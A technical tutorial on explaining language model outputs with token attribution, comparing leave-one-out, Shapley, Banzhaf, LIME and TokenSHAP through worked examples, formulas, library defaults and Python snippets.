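# Explaining language model outputs token by token with TokenSHAP and LIME

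## What a token attribution score measures

Token attribution scores each piece of a prompt by how much it contributed to a language model's answer. Someone who gets a wrong or surprising answer can use the scores to see which words it depended on. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, scores the parts of an input to any classifier, meaning a program that sorts inputs into categories. TokenSHAP, from 2024, applies the idea to large language models. Both methods delete parts of the input, run the model again and record how much the answer changes, and neither needs access to the model's internals.

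### Tokens, text and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, but a token can begin or end in the middle of a word. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), the text "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". A score for "ik" would not be useful, which is one reason to score larger pieces. A *unit* is a piece of the prompt that a method keeps or removes as a whole, such as a token, a word, a sentence or a block of code.

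The model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* therefore calls the model "just a classifier", with tokens as the categories. In its example, the prompt is the eight-token question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", and the most likely first token of the reply is "No", with a log probability of about −1.02. Google Cloud's documentation defines a log probability as the logarithm of the probability, so a value closer to zero means a more likely token. A log probability of −1.02 is a probability of about 36%.

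An explanation depends a good deal on whether the person producing it can see these probabilities. Suppose that deleting one word lowers the probability of "No" from 36% to 25%, but "No" is still the most likely token. Someone who can see the probabilities can easily measure the drop. Someone with *black-box access* sees only the output text. If the model always picks its most likely token, its reply will still begin with "No", and the deleted word will seem to have had no effect.

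Several commercial interfaces return text without log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for log probabilities among the fields that its interface ignores. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the two newer models returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A reply described this as the intended behaviour for the 3.X models. People who run open-weight models on their own machines do not face this restriction.

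### The shared recipe

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, went through 26 explanation methods, LIME among them, and found that they differ in only three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to boil the measurements down to a summary. For a prompt, the procedure looks like this:

1. Cut the prompt into units.
2. Pick some sets of units to keep, and write out the altered prompt that each set leaves. Such a set is a *coalition*, a term from cooperative game theory, where coalitions of players earn a payoff together.
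3. Run the model on every altered prompt. Each run is one *model call*, and the calls make up most of the cost.
4. Turn each response into a number. The rule for doing so is the *value function*, and v(S) is the number it gives for coalition S.
5. Combine the numbers into one *attribution score* per unit.

Two recent papers define the value function differently. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of a patient's symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and treated each symptom as a unit. Their value function needs only the text of the model's answers. A second, small model converts the answers to the full prompt and an altered prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the value is the similarity of the two lists. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) used open models and prompts with four units, which allow 16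 coalitions. The value of a coalition was the log probability of a particular answer.

The value function v(S) determines what the scores measure. If v(S) measures similarity to the original answer, a high score marks a unit that the answer depended on, whether or not that answer was correct. If v(S) measures correctness, the same unit could get a negative score because it pushed the model toward a wrong answer. Covert and colleagues list methods of both kinds, and readers need to know which kind produced a set of scores to interpret them.

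Each token of the answer can also have its own value function. The eight-token question above and a six-token reply would then produce 48 scores, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out. The procedure explains the first reply token, appends it to the input, and keeps it fixed while explaining the next one. It repeats these steps for the rest of the reply.

### A worked example

For example, in the prompt "Sort list descending", "Sort" is unit 1, "list" is unit 2 and "descending" is unit 3. The value v(S) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the response to coalition S is to the response to the full prompt. Three units form eight coalitions. The values below are invented.

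| Units kept | Altered prompt | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (empty) | 0 |
| 1 | Sort | 0.4 |
| 2 | list | 0.1 |
| 3 | descending | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | Sort list | 0.6 |
| 1, 3 | Sort descending | 0.7 |
| 2, 3 | list descending | 0.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Sort list descending | 1 |

How much "Sort" contributes depends on which other words are already in the prompt. It raises the value by 0.4 when added to the empty prompt, by 0.5 when added to "list", by 0.6 when added to "descending", and by 0.8 when added to both. Each of these differences, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is a *marginal contribution* of unit i to coalition S. Each of the three words has four marginal contributions, and the scoring rules below differ only in how they combine them into one number.

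**Leave-one-out** takes the last contribution and drops the rest. With N for the set of all units, the score of unit i is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for "Sort", 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for "list", and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for "descending". The rule takes little compute, with one model call per unit plus one for the full prompt. It also shows something people want to know, which is what would have happened without a given word. But the three scores add up to 1.5, while the value of the whole prompt is only 1.

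**The Shapley value**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages over every order in which the units could arrive. Three units have six orders. "Sort" comes first in two of them and adds 0.4 each time. It comes last in two and adds 0.8 each time. In one order it follows "list" alone and adds 0.5, and in one it follows "descending" alone and adds 0.6. The average is 3.5 / 6, or 0.583. For n units the general formula is

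$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the units of S arrive before unit i. With three units it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single unit and 1/3 for the pair. The same sum gives "list" 0.183 and "descending" 0.233.

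The Shapley value owes its popularity to a handful of axioms, which are conditions that a fair division ought to meet:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gain of the full prompt over the empty one.
- *Symmetry*: two units that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- *Null player*: a unit that never changes the value gets zero.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions and a fourth, that the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. Game theorists usually set v(∅), the payoff of an empty coalition in the efficiency axiom, to zero, but an empty string is a valid prompt and a language model may reply to it. Naudot and colleagues therefore use the empty prompt's value as the baseline. They also prove that efficiency can fail when the model picks its tokens at random and the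 method draws a new response each time the same coalition comes up.

**The Banzhaf value**, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition of the other units the same weight:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value of "Sort" is the plain average of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.575. It is also the difference between the mean value of the four coalitions with "Sort" (0.675) and the mean value of the four without it (0.1).

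| Unit | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "Sort" | 0.8 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| 2, "list" | 0.3 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| 3, "descending" | 0.4 | 0.233 | 0.225 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1 | 0.975 |

### Why the scores differ

The three rules give different scores because some of the prompt's value comes from combinations of words. Separately, the three words are worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.6 in total. "Sort list" is worth 0.1 more than the sum of its two words, and "Sort descending" is worth 0.2 more. "List descending" has no such bonus. The full prompt adds another 0.1 that no single word or pair accounts for. Combinations therefore account for 0.4 of the total value of 1, and the rules differ in how they assign that 0.4 to individual words.

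Leave-one-out gives each bonus in full to every word involved, because deleting any of them removes the whole bonus. It therefore counts the pair bonuses twice and the three-word bonus three times, so its scores add up to 1.5. Shapley splits each bonus equally among the words involved. Banzhaf also splits the pair bonuses equally, but it gives each word only a quarter of the three-word bonus, leaving the last quarter, 0.025, unassigned.

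All three rules put "Sort" first and "list" last here, but the choice of rule can matter for other prompts. If two separate sentences in a prompt each ask for an answer in French, and either would be enough, deleting one changes nothing. Leave-one-out therefore scores both sentences at zero, while Shapley and Banzhaf give each half the credit. Covert and colleagues warn that removing one item at a time can make a group of overlapping features look worthless when the group is important. A proof by Naudot and colleagues uses the opposite case, in which two units are worth nothing apart and 1 together, so leave-one-out gives each of them the full 1.

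The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf is less clear. Saying that a word accounts for 58% of the effect requires scores that add up to the total, which only Shapley guarantees. Banzhaf is useful when units change size, because the Banzhaf value of two merged units is the sum of their separate values. In the example, "list descending" has a Banzhaf value of 0.4 as a single unit, which is 0.175 plus 0.225. Its Shapley value is also 0.4, but the two words' separate Shapley values add up to 0.417. Covert and colleagues favour Shapley overall but concede that the better property may depend on the use.

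Computing exact Shapley or Banzhaf values requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which takes eight model calls for the example and over a million for a prompt of twenty units. TokenSHAP therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and LIME fits a surrogate, usually a linear model, to v(S) for a sample of coalitions. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method despite its similar name. It computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour lookup over the tokens of the context and does not rerun the language model on altered prompts.

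### What the score leaves open

The score of 0.583 for "Sort" depends only on the eight values in the table. Two models that produce the same eight values get the same scores, even if one runs a sorting procedure internally and the other has memorised a stock reply. The scores describe how the output depends on the input, not the computation in between, which researchers have to study by examining the model's internal activity. The scores also apply only to this prompt, and "Sort" may matter more or less in another.

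Even as a description of behaviour, a score covers only what its value function measures. Valencia-Clavijo's experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, illustrate this. A typical prompt mentions that a wheel or spinner stopped at 10, or at 65, and then asks what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. The number is one of the four units. Valencia-Clavijo computed the number's exact Banzhaf value for each of 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, and averaged the results.

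In most of the tests on six open models, the higher number raised the model's estimate. The number's score generally rose too for Gemma-2B, but for GPT-Neo-125M it often fell while the estimate rose. This can happen because the estimate depends only on how probable the answers are relative to one another. If the number made all 101 answers more probable by the same factor, its average score would rise but the estimate would not change.

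## Running LIME on a prompt

LIME runs the model on many randomly shortened copies of a prompt and fits a linear formula, called the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate predicts the value of a shortened prompt by adding up one number for every word still in it, and those numbers are the attribution scores. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method. They expected a linear formula to describe a complicated model only on inputs close to the one being explained, which is what "local" means in LIME's name.

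### The procedure

1. Split the prompt into words, which are LIME's usual units for text.
2. Draw a *mask*, a row of ones and zeros that marks which words to keep. A mask is a coalition written in digits: in "Sort list descending", 101 keeps "Sort" and "descending". LIME's text library first draws how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws which ones.
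3. Delete the masked words, run the model on what remains and turn the response into a value v(S).
4. Give the sample a weight, which is higher the fewer words are missing.
5. Repeat for the whole sample budget, fit the surrogate and read off one coefficient per word.

For m sampled coalitions S₁ to Sₘ, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \pi(S_k)\Bigl[v(S_k)-\beta_0-\sum_{i\in S_k}\beta_i\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i^2$$

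The coefficient βᵢ is the score of word i, the intercept β₀ is the surrogate's prediction for an empty prompt, and π(S) is the weight. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and stabilizes the fit when there are few samples. Ribeiro and colleagues picked K words with the lasso, a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those words by ordinary least squares.

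The coefficients are in the units of the value function. In an example from LIME's documentation, a classifier assigns a newsgroup post to "atheism" with probability 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP", which come from the post's header, have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Without them the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and deleting them does bring it close to that.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and limited both to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words the classifiers used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A procedure that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where a single deletion often doesn't change the prediction. This is good evidence for LIME on models that check for a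 handful of words, but language models also respond to word order and grammar, which these classifiers ignored.

### Weights and default settings

The weight function is LIME's *kernel*. For text, the library computes it from the cosine distance between the mask and a row of ones, multiplied by 100. If S keeps |S| of n words, this comes to

$$D(S)=100\left(1-\sqrt{|S|/n}\right),\qquad \pi(S)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(S)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

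where w is the kernel width. At the default width of 25, a prompt that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98. The weight is 0.50 when half the words are gone and 0.14 when three quarters are, so "local" covers a lot of badly damaged prompts. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the weight depends only on the number of deletions. Deleting "not" therefore moves a prompt exactly as far from the original as deleting "the".

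The source code and the API documentation of LIME agree on these defaults:

| Setting | Default for text |
|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000, including the original |
| Kernel width | 25 |
| Distance | cosine, times 100 |
| Words reported | 10 |
| Surrogate | ridge regression (λ = 1 in the code) |
| Repeated words | deleted everywhere at once |

Papers give the kernel width in several ways. Mardaoui and Garreau leave out the factor of 100, so their default is 0.25. The original paper writes the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), without the 2, which makes the default about 35 on the library's scale. Both describe the same kernel as the library. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, say they ran the official implementation "with default parameters" but give the width as 0.75. This probably comes from the library's explainer for tables, where the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number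 of columns. In the text explainer, a width of 0.75 would make nearly all the samples useless. For a prompt of 100 words, a sample with one word deleted would still have a weight of 0.80, but a sample with five deleted would have a weight of 0.003.

Limiting the report to ten words can change their scores. The library fits all the words once, keeps the ten with the largest coefficients and then fits only those ten again. If the second fit leaves out a word that mattered, the coefficients of the remaining words absorb part of its effect, because words tend to be present together in LIME's samples. They do so because some samples lose few words and others lose nearly all. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, any two words in a long text appear together in about a third of the samples, compared with a quarter if words were deleted independently. Setting the limit to at least the number of words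 avoids the problem.

Other libraries implement LIME with different settings. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, draws 100 altered inputs by default and deletes each unit with probability 0.5. Anyone who reports LIME scores should also state the library and settings used.

### Getting a number from generated text

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME for classifiers, which return a probability for each category. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) call the interpretation of generative models "fundamentally ill-posed", since the output is a whole text and nothing fixes which aspect of it to explain. The algorithm needs little adapting, because even for a classifier LIME fits a single real number per sample, and any value function can supply that number. People mostly use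 one of two value functions.

**The log probability of the original answer.** Run the full prompt once and save the answer y. For each altered prompt x_S, give the model x_S followed by y, and add up the log probabilities of the tokens of y:

$$v(S)=\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Because the model only scores text that the caller supplies, generation adds no randomness. The method needs log probabilities for that text, so in practice it mostly suits open-weight models.

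Logarithms also suit a linear surrogate. Suppose each of two words triples the probability of the answer, from 0.1 to 0.3 with one word and to 0.9 with both. Whichever word is added first raises the probability by 0.2 and the other raises it by 0.6, but each adds about 1.1 to the log probability, so the linear formula fits exactly. However, log probabilities have no lower limit. If an altered prompt gives one token of the answer a probability of one in a billion, that token alone contributes −20.7 and can outweigh the rest of the answer.

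The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and ridge regression is linear in the values it fits. So with the same samples and no word selection, a prompt word's score for the whole answer equals the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens. One set of model calls is therefore enough to score every prompt word against every answer token. The user can also explain a single sentence of a long answer by summing the scores over that sentence's tokens.

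LIME can use the similarity of the new answer to the original one as the value it fits. Naudot and colleagues use this value function, which needs only the text of the answers. If the model picks its tokens at random, though, even the full prompt can produce a different answer each time, and LIME will fit that noise along with the effects of the words.

With either value function in place as `score`, the library does the rest:

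```python
import numpy as np
from lime.lime_text import LimeTextExplainer

def value(prompts):                  # receives a list of altered prompts
    return np.array([[score(p)] for p in prompts])

explainer = LimeTextExplainer(bow=False, mask_string="", random_state=0)
exp = explainer.explain_instance(prompt, value, labels=(0,),
                                 num_features=1000, num_samples=500)
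print(exp.as_list(label=0), exp.intercept, exp.score, exp.local_pred)
```

Setting `bow=False` treats each occurrence of a word as its own unit, which the documentation recommends for models that use word order. With this setting, the library replaces removed words with "UNKWORDZ" by default. The empty `mask_string` deletes them instead, leaving spaces and punctuation in place. Setting `num_features=1000` keeps every word in the explanation for prompts of up to 1,000 words. The sample count of 500 is a compromise. Ribeiro and colleagues made 5,000 calls to a random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but 5,000 calls to a language model can be slow and expensive.

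### What the coefficients estimate

The three-word prompt "Sort list descending" shows how closely LIME is related to the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Take all eight masks, give each the same weight and drop the ridge penalty. The best-fitting surrogate is

$$\hat v = -0.1 + 0.575\,z_1 + 0.175\,z_2 + 0.225\,z_3$$

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not. The three coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. Each word is present in half of the eight masks, and each of the other words is present equally often with it and without it. The fit therefore reduces to comparing the mean value with the word and without it, as the Banzhaf value does. The intercept of −0.1 is the surrogate's prediction for the empty prompt, whose real value is 0. For the full prompt it predicts 0.875 instead of 1.

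A different kernel gives the Shapley values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) described LIME's examples as approximations of Shapley-type values with another weighting. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this the basis of SHAP, a family of methods that assign each feature an importance value for one prediction. The version for arbitrary models, KernelSHAP, is in the words of *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) a combination of "linear LIME with Shapley values". It uses the weights

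$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula divides by zero for the empty prompt and the full one, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. This means that β₀ = v(∅) and the coefficients add up to v(N) − v(∅). With three words, the other six masks each get a weight of 1/3. Minimising the squared error under the two constraints gives exactly the Shapley values.

LIME's default settings produce neither result. The table also lists the average the library should return for each of the eight values, using 5,000 samples and the ridge penalty, at the default width and at a width of 10.

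| Fit | "Sort" | "list" | "descending" | Predicted value of full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Banzhaf) | 0.575 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.875 |
| Shapley kernel | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 1 |
| LIME, width 25 | 0.573 | 0.122 | 0.198 | 0.797 |
| LIME, width 10 | 0.431 | −0.064 | 0.035 | 0.635 |

At the default width, the surrogate predicts a value of 0.80 for the full prompt, the one it is meant to explain, but the real value is 1. The library includes the full prompt only once among the 5,000 samples, so the three-word bonus, which only that prompt earns, has almost no influence on the fit. The library also reports R², the share of the variation in the values that the surrogate accounts for. Here R² is about 0.98, so a user who checked only that figure would miss the error. Comparing `local_pred`, the surrogate's prediction for the full prompt, with the real value would show the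 error and takes no further model calls.

For longer texts, Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. With a very wide kernel, and up to a constant factor, the coefficient of word j in a text of d distinct words is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid j\text{ present}]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f\mid k\text{ present}]$$

where f is the model's output. A word scores high if the output is higher on average when it is present than when some other typical word is. They analysed the library as it stood in October 2020, without the step that selects ten words, and with older classifiers in mind. But the limit depends only on the model's outputs for the altered texts, so the same reasoning covers v(S) for a language model, as long as v(S) is bounded.

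Their results also show how LIME divides credit among words that work only together. Suppose the value is 1 if p particular words are all present, and 0 otherwise. In a long text, each of those words gets a coefficient of about

$$\frac{\alpha_p-\alpha_{p+1}}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$$

where αₚ is the average weight of a sample, counting a sample as zero unless it keeps all p words. Words that play no part get close to zero. The next table compares this with the scoring rules from the worked example.

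| Words needed together | Leave-one-out | LIME, width 25 | LIME, very wide kernel | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

LIME's scores depend on the kernel width. If the kernel is very narrow, only prompts missing about one word count, and the scores approach leave-one-out scores as long as the ridge penalty is negligible. A very wide kernel gives scores close to Shapley and Banzhaf values. The default width lies in between, so LIME's scores for a language model are not estimates of any of the three.

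### Sensitivity to the kernel width

Changing the width can reverse the sign of a score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 10 on the library's scale and positive above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and write that the default "does not seem satisfactory in many respects". According to the documentation of ELI5, another Python library with a version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give "opposite explanations".

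The same thing happens to "list" in the worked example. Adding "list" never lowers the value, yet at a width of 10 its score is −0.064. At that width, prompts with one word or none carry almost no weight, so the fit depends on the three two-word prompts and the single copy of the original. Comparing the two-word prompts shows which words matter more than others, but it gives little information about how much a word adds, because the prompts all have the same length. The ridge penalty therefore pulls the overall level of the scores towards zero, which leaves the weakest word, "list", with a negative score.

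A negative LIME score is therefore weak evidence that a word worked against the answer, and it helps to repeat the fit at several widths before drawing that conclusion. The width affects only the weights, so the user can save the values of the altered prompts and reuse them for each fit without calling the model again.

### Differences between runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same prompt can give different scores. The library's own tests run LIME on one newsgroup post and require the results to differ between two random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) and to be identical when the seed is the same. Fixing the seed makes an explanation reproducible but not more accurate, since another seed would have been just as good.

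Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued instead that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The severity of the problem depends mostly on the number of samples per word. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a review of 35 distinct words, using a simple decision tree as the model and the default settings, which take 5,000 samples per run. The results closely matched their theory. Their general guarantee, however, requires a number of samples that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default width, includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰. That is a worst case and much too pessimistic for the review. But a budget of 500 calls for a 300-word prompt provides far fewer samples per word than those runs had.

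When the model is deterministic, the noise comes from whatever the linear formula cannot fit. If the words of "Sort list descending" contributed independently, any sample of masks sufficient to separate their effects would give the same coefficients, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty. They do not, and the surrogate with equal weights is off by about 0.075 on a typical mask. With 20 masks drawn at random, this gives each score a standard error of about 0.03, which is large compared with the score of 0.175 for "list". With 500 masks, the standard error falls below 0.01. A model that samples its answers at random adds more noise.

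The simplest remedy is to use more samples. In a demonstration with character-level units and 5,000 samples, ELI5's *TextExplainer* agreed with the classifier's top category on 56% of new altered texts, weighted by closeness. Using 50,000 samples raised this to 86%. Mihaila and colleagues also list several modified versions of LIME that aim to reduce the variation between runs. DLIME replaces the random samples with a fixed or clustered neighbourhood, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests, BayLIME fits a Bayesian surrogate, and GLIME and OptiLIME revise the sampling or the weighting. Mihaila and colleagues object that these methods typically still delete words and so show the model broken text. Their own method, LIME-LLM, has a language model fill the gaps instead.

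Less variation is useful, but a stable score can still be wrong. A method with a fixed neighbourhood returns the same scores every time, even if that neighbourhood is a poor choice. The simplest check for users of the standard library is to run LIME with several seeds and report the range of scores for each word. If the order of two words changes between runs, the data do not support ranking one above the other.

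### What a linear surrogate misses

A linear formula gives a word the same effect whatever the rest of the prompt contains. For example, suppose one value is 1 only if both of two words are present, and another is 1 if either word is present. A fit with equal weights over the four masks gives both words a score of 0.5 in both cases. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether both words were necessary or either was enough, which matters to someone editing the prompt. The intercept differs, at −0.25 when both are necessary and +0.25 when either is enough. R² is only 0.67 in both cases, a sign that the words interact.

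Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user. ELI5 does this on altered texts held out from the fit. The standard LIME library computes R² on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate, which overstates the fit when samples are few. With 100 samples and 50 words, a surrogate fitted to pure noise without a ridge penalty would reach an R² of about 0.5.

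ELI5's documentation gives an example of a failure that the fit reveals. An artificial classifier assigned a text to medicine if it contained the word "medication" or had an odd number of characters. The explanation highlighted "medication" but missed the length rule. The surrogate agreed with this classifier on 79% of the fresh texts, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier on the same text. Adding length to the surrogate's features raised agreement to 100%.

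A good fit can also be misleading. In another test, the authors changed at most three characters of the text at a time. The surrogate matched the classifier's top category more than 99.9% of the time, but only because such small changes hardly ever altered that category, and it predicted the probabilities badly. A language model that gives the same answer to almost every altered prompt would produce the same misleading fit. Looking at the spread of v(S) before reading the scores therefore helps, because there is little to explain if the values barely vary.

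If the surrogate fits poorly, the user can change it. ELI5's default version adds pairs of neighbouring words as features, so it can represent a phrase such as "not good". ELI5 also accepts a small decision tree, which can express that one word matters only when another is missing. On a post about kidney stones, a two-level tree used only the words "kidney" and "pain" and still agreed with the classifier on 98% of the fresh texts. Both options help only if the samples contain the relevant word combinations, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length.

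## Running TokenSHAP on a prompt

Like LIME, TokenSHAP runs the model on altered copies of the prompt and turns each response into a number. LIME then fits a surrogate model to these numbers, while TokenSHAP scores each word by taking the average for the copies that contain it and subtracting the average for the copies that lack it. With many random subsets of the prompt's words, this difference approaches the Banzhaf value, although *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) presents it as an estimate of the Shapley value. With the setting used in the authors' code examples, TokenSHAP ranks words exactly as leave-one-out does.

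### The procedure

1. Split the prompt into n units, which can be tokens or longer strings.
2. Run the model on the full prompt and save the response as the *baseline*.
3. Run the model on the n prompts that each lack one unit.
4. Draw more coalitions at random and run those too. The *sampling ratio* r, a setting from 0 to 1, is the share of all possible coalitions to run. At zero, the method stops after step 3.
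5. Compute v(S), the similarity of each response to the baseline.
6. Score each unit by the difference between two averages.
7. Normalise the scores and colour the prompt with them.

If 𝒞 is the set of coalitions from steps 3 and 4, the score in step 6 is

$$\hat\phi_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{S\in\mathcal C,\;i\in S}v(S)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{S\in\mathcal C,\;i\notin S}v(S)$$

The authors' library does all of this in one call:

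```python
from token_shap import LocalModel, StringSplitter, TokenSHAP

explainer = TokenSHAP(LocalModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct"),
                      StringSplitter())
table = explainer.analyze("Sort list descending", sampling_ratio=0.0)
```

This follows the interface on Goldshmidt and Horovicz's project page, *TokenSHAP*. PyPI, Python's package index, documents a different constructor for version 0.2.1. That constructor takes a model name, a tokenizer path and the address of a server running Ollama, a program for running open models locally. Code written for one interface may fail with the other.

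### Comparing responses with TF-IDF

The value function measures how far two responses use the same words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in a collection of texts. In its simplest form, the number for word w in text d is

$$\text{tfidf}(w,d)=\text{count}(w,d)\times\ln\frac{M}{M_w}$$

where M is the number of texts in the collection and M_w is the number that contain w. A word that appears in most of the texts counts for little. The cosine similarity of two such lists, a and b, is

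$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

which is 1 if the responses use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

Suppose the baseline is "Call sorted then reverse" and two altered prompts produce "Call sorted" and "Call help". "Call" appears in all three responses, so its weight is ln(3/3), or zero. "Sorted" appears in two, so its weight is 0.41, and each remaining word has a weight of 1.10. The similarity to the baseline is 0.25 for "Call sorted" and 0 for "Call help". The Python library scikit-learn smooths the formula by default so that a word that appears in every text keeps some weight, which changes the similarities to 0.56 and 0.18.

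Horovicz and Goldshmidt do not specify which version of the formula they used or which texts made up the collection. If the collection consists of the run's own responses, the value of one coalition depends slightly on which other coalitions the run happened to include.

TF-IDF also ignores word order and meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have a similarity of 1, and a paraphrase that shares no words with the baseline has a similarity of 0. Horovicz and Goldshmidt, who developed TokenSHAP, compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, in their later methods. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses them to score the tools available to an AI agent, and *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses them to score the objects in an image.

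### How many coalitions the method runs

The pseudocode in the TokenSHAP paper contains an error that would prevent step 4 from ever happening. It sets the total number of coalitions to

$$\min\bigl(n,\ \lfloor(2^n-1)\,r\rfloor\bigr)$$

and then draws that number minus n at random. The minimum can't exceed n, so the number of random coalitions is never above zero, whatever the ratio. The text of the paper describes random samples and reports an experiment with them, so this is almost certainly a misprint. Either dropping the minimum or replacing it with a maximum gives a rule that works.

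Later versions of the procedure don't have the problem. One is an adaptation of the TokenSHAP code on Hugging Face, which carries the TokenSHAP authors' copyright notice and classifies the sentiment of financial news. It computes (2ⁿ − 1)r and applies an optional cap. If the result is no larger than n, it runs only the leave-one-out prompts. Horovicz's AgentSHAP, which is part of the same library as TokenSHAP, instead adds r(2ⁿ − n − 1) random coalitions to the n leave-one-out ones. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) uses the AgentSHAP rule with a cap of 800 coalitions to explain a language model that classifies table rows.

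The same ratio therefore has very different effects on short and long prompts. "Why is the sky blue?" has five words and 31 non-empty coalitions. In the adapted code, a ratio of 0.1 allows three coalitions, fewer than the five leave-one-out prompts, so the code adds no random coalitions. A ratio of 0.2 allows six, so it adds one. For a 20-word prompt, a ratio of 0.1 means more than 100,000 model calls. It is easier to set the number of coalitions directly.

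Many people run TokenSHAP with no random coalitions. Both code examples on the project page set the ratio to 0.0, which is also the default in the adapted TokenSHAP class. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a ratio of zero for FeatureSHAP, a version of TokenSHAP for larger units, to reduce computation.

### A ratio of zero gives leave-one-out

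At a ratio of zero, each unit is missing from exactly one prompt and present in the other n − 1. Write uᵢ for v(N ∖ {i}), the similarity when unit i alone is missing, and ū for the mean of these n similarities. Then

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{n\bar u-u_i}{n-1}-u_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar u-u_i)$$

Only uᵢ differs between units, and the leave-one-out score is v(N) − uᵢ, so the two methods always rank the units in the same order. TokenSHAP at this setting is leave-one-out with the mean subtracted and the result multiplied by n/(n − 1).

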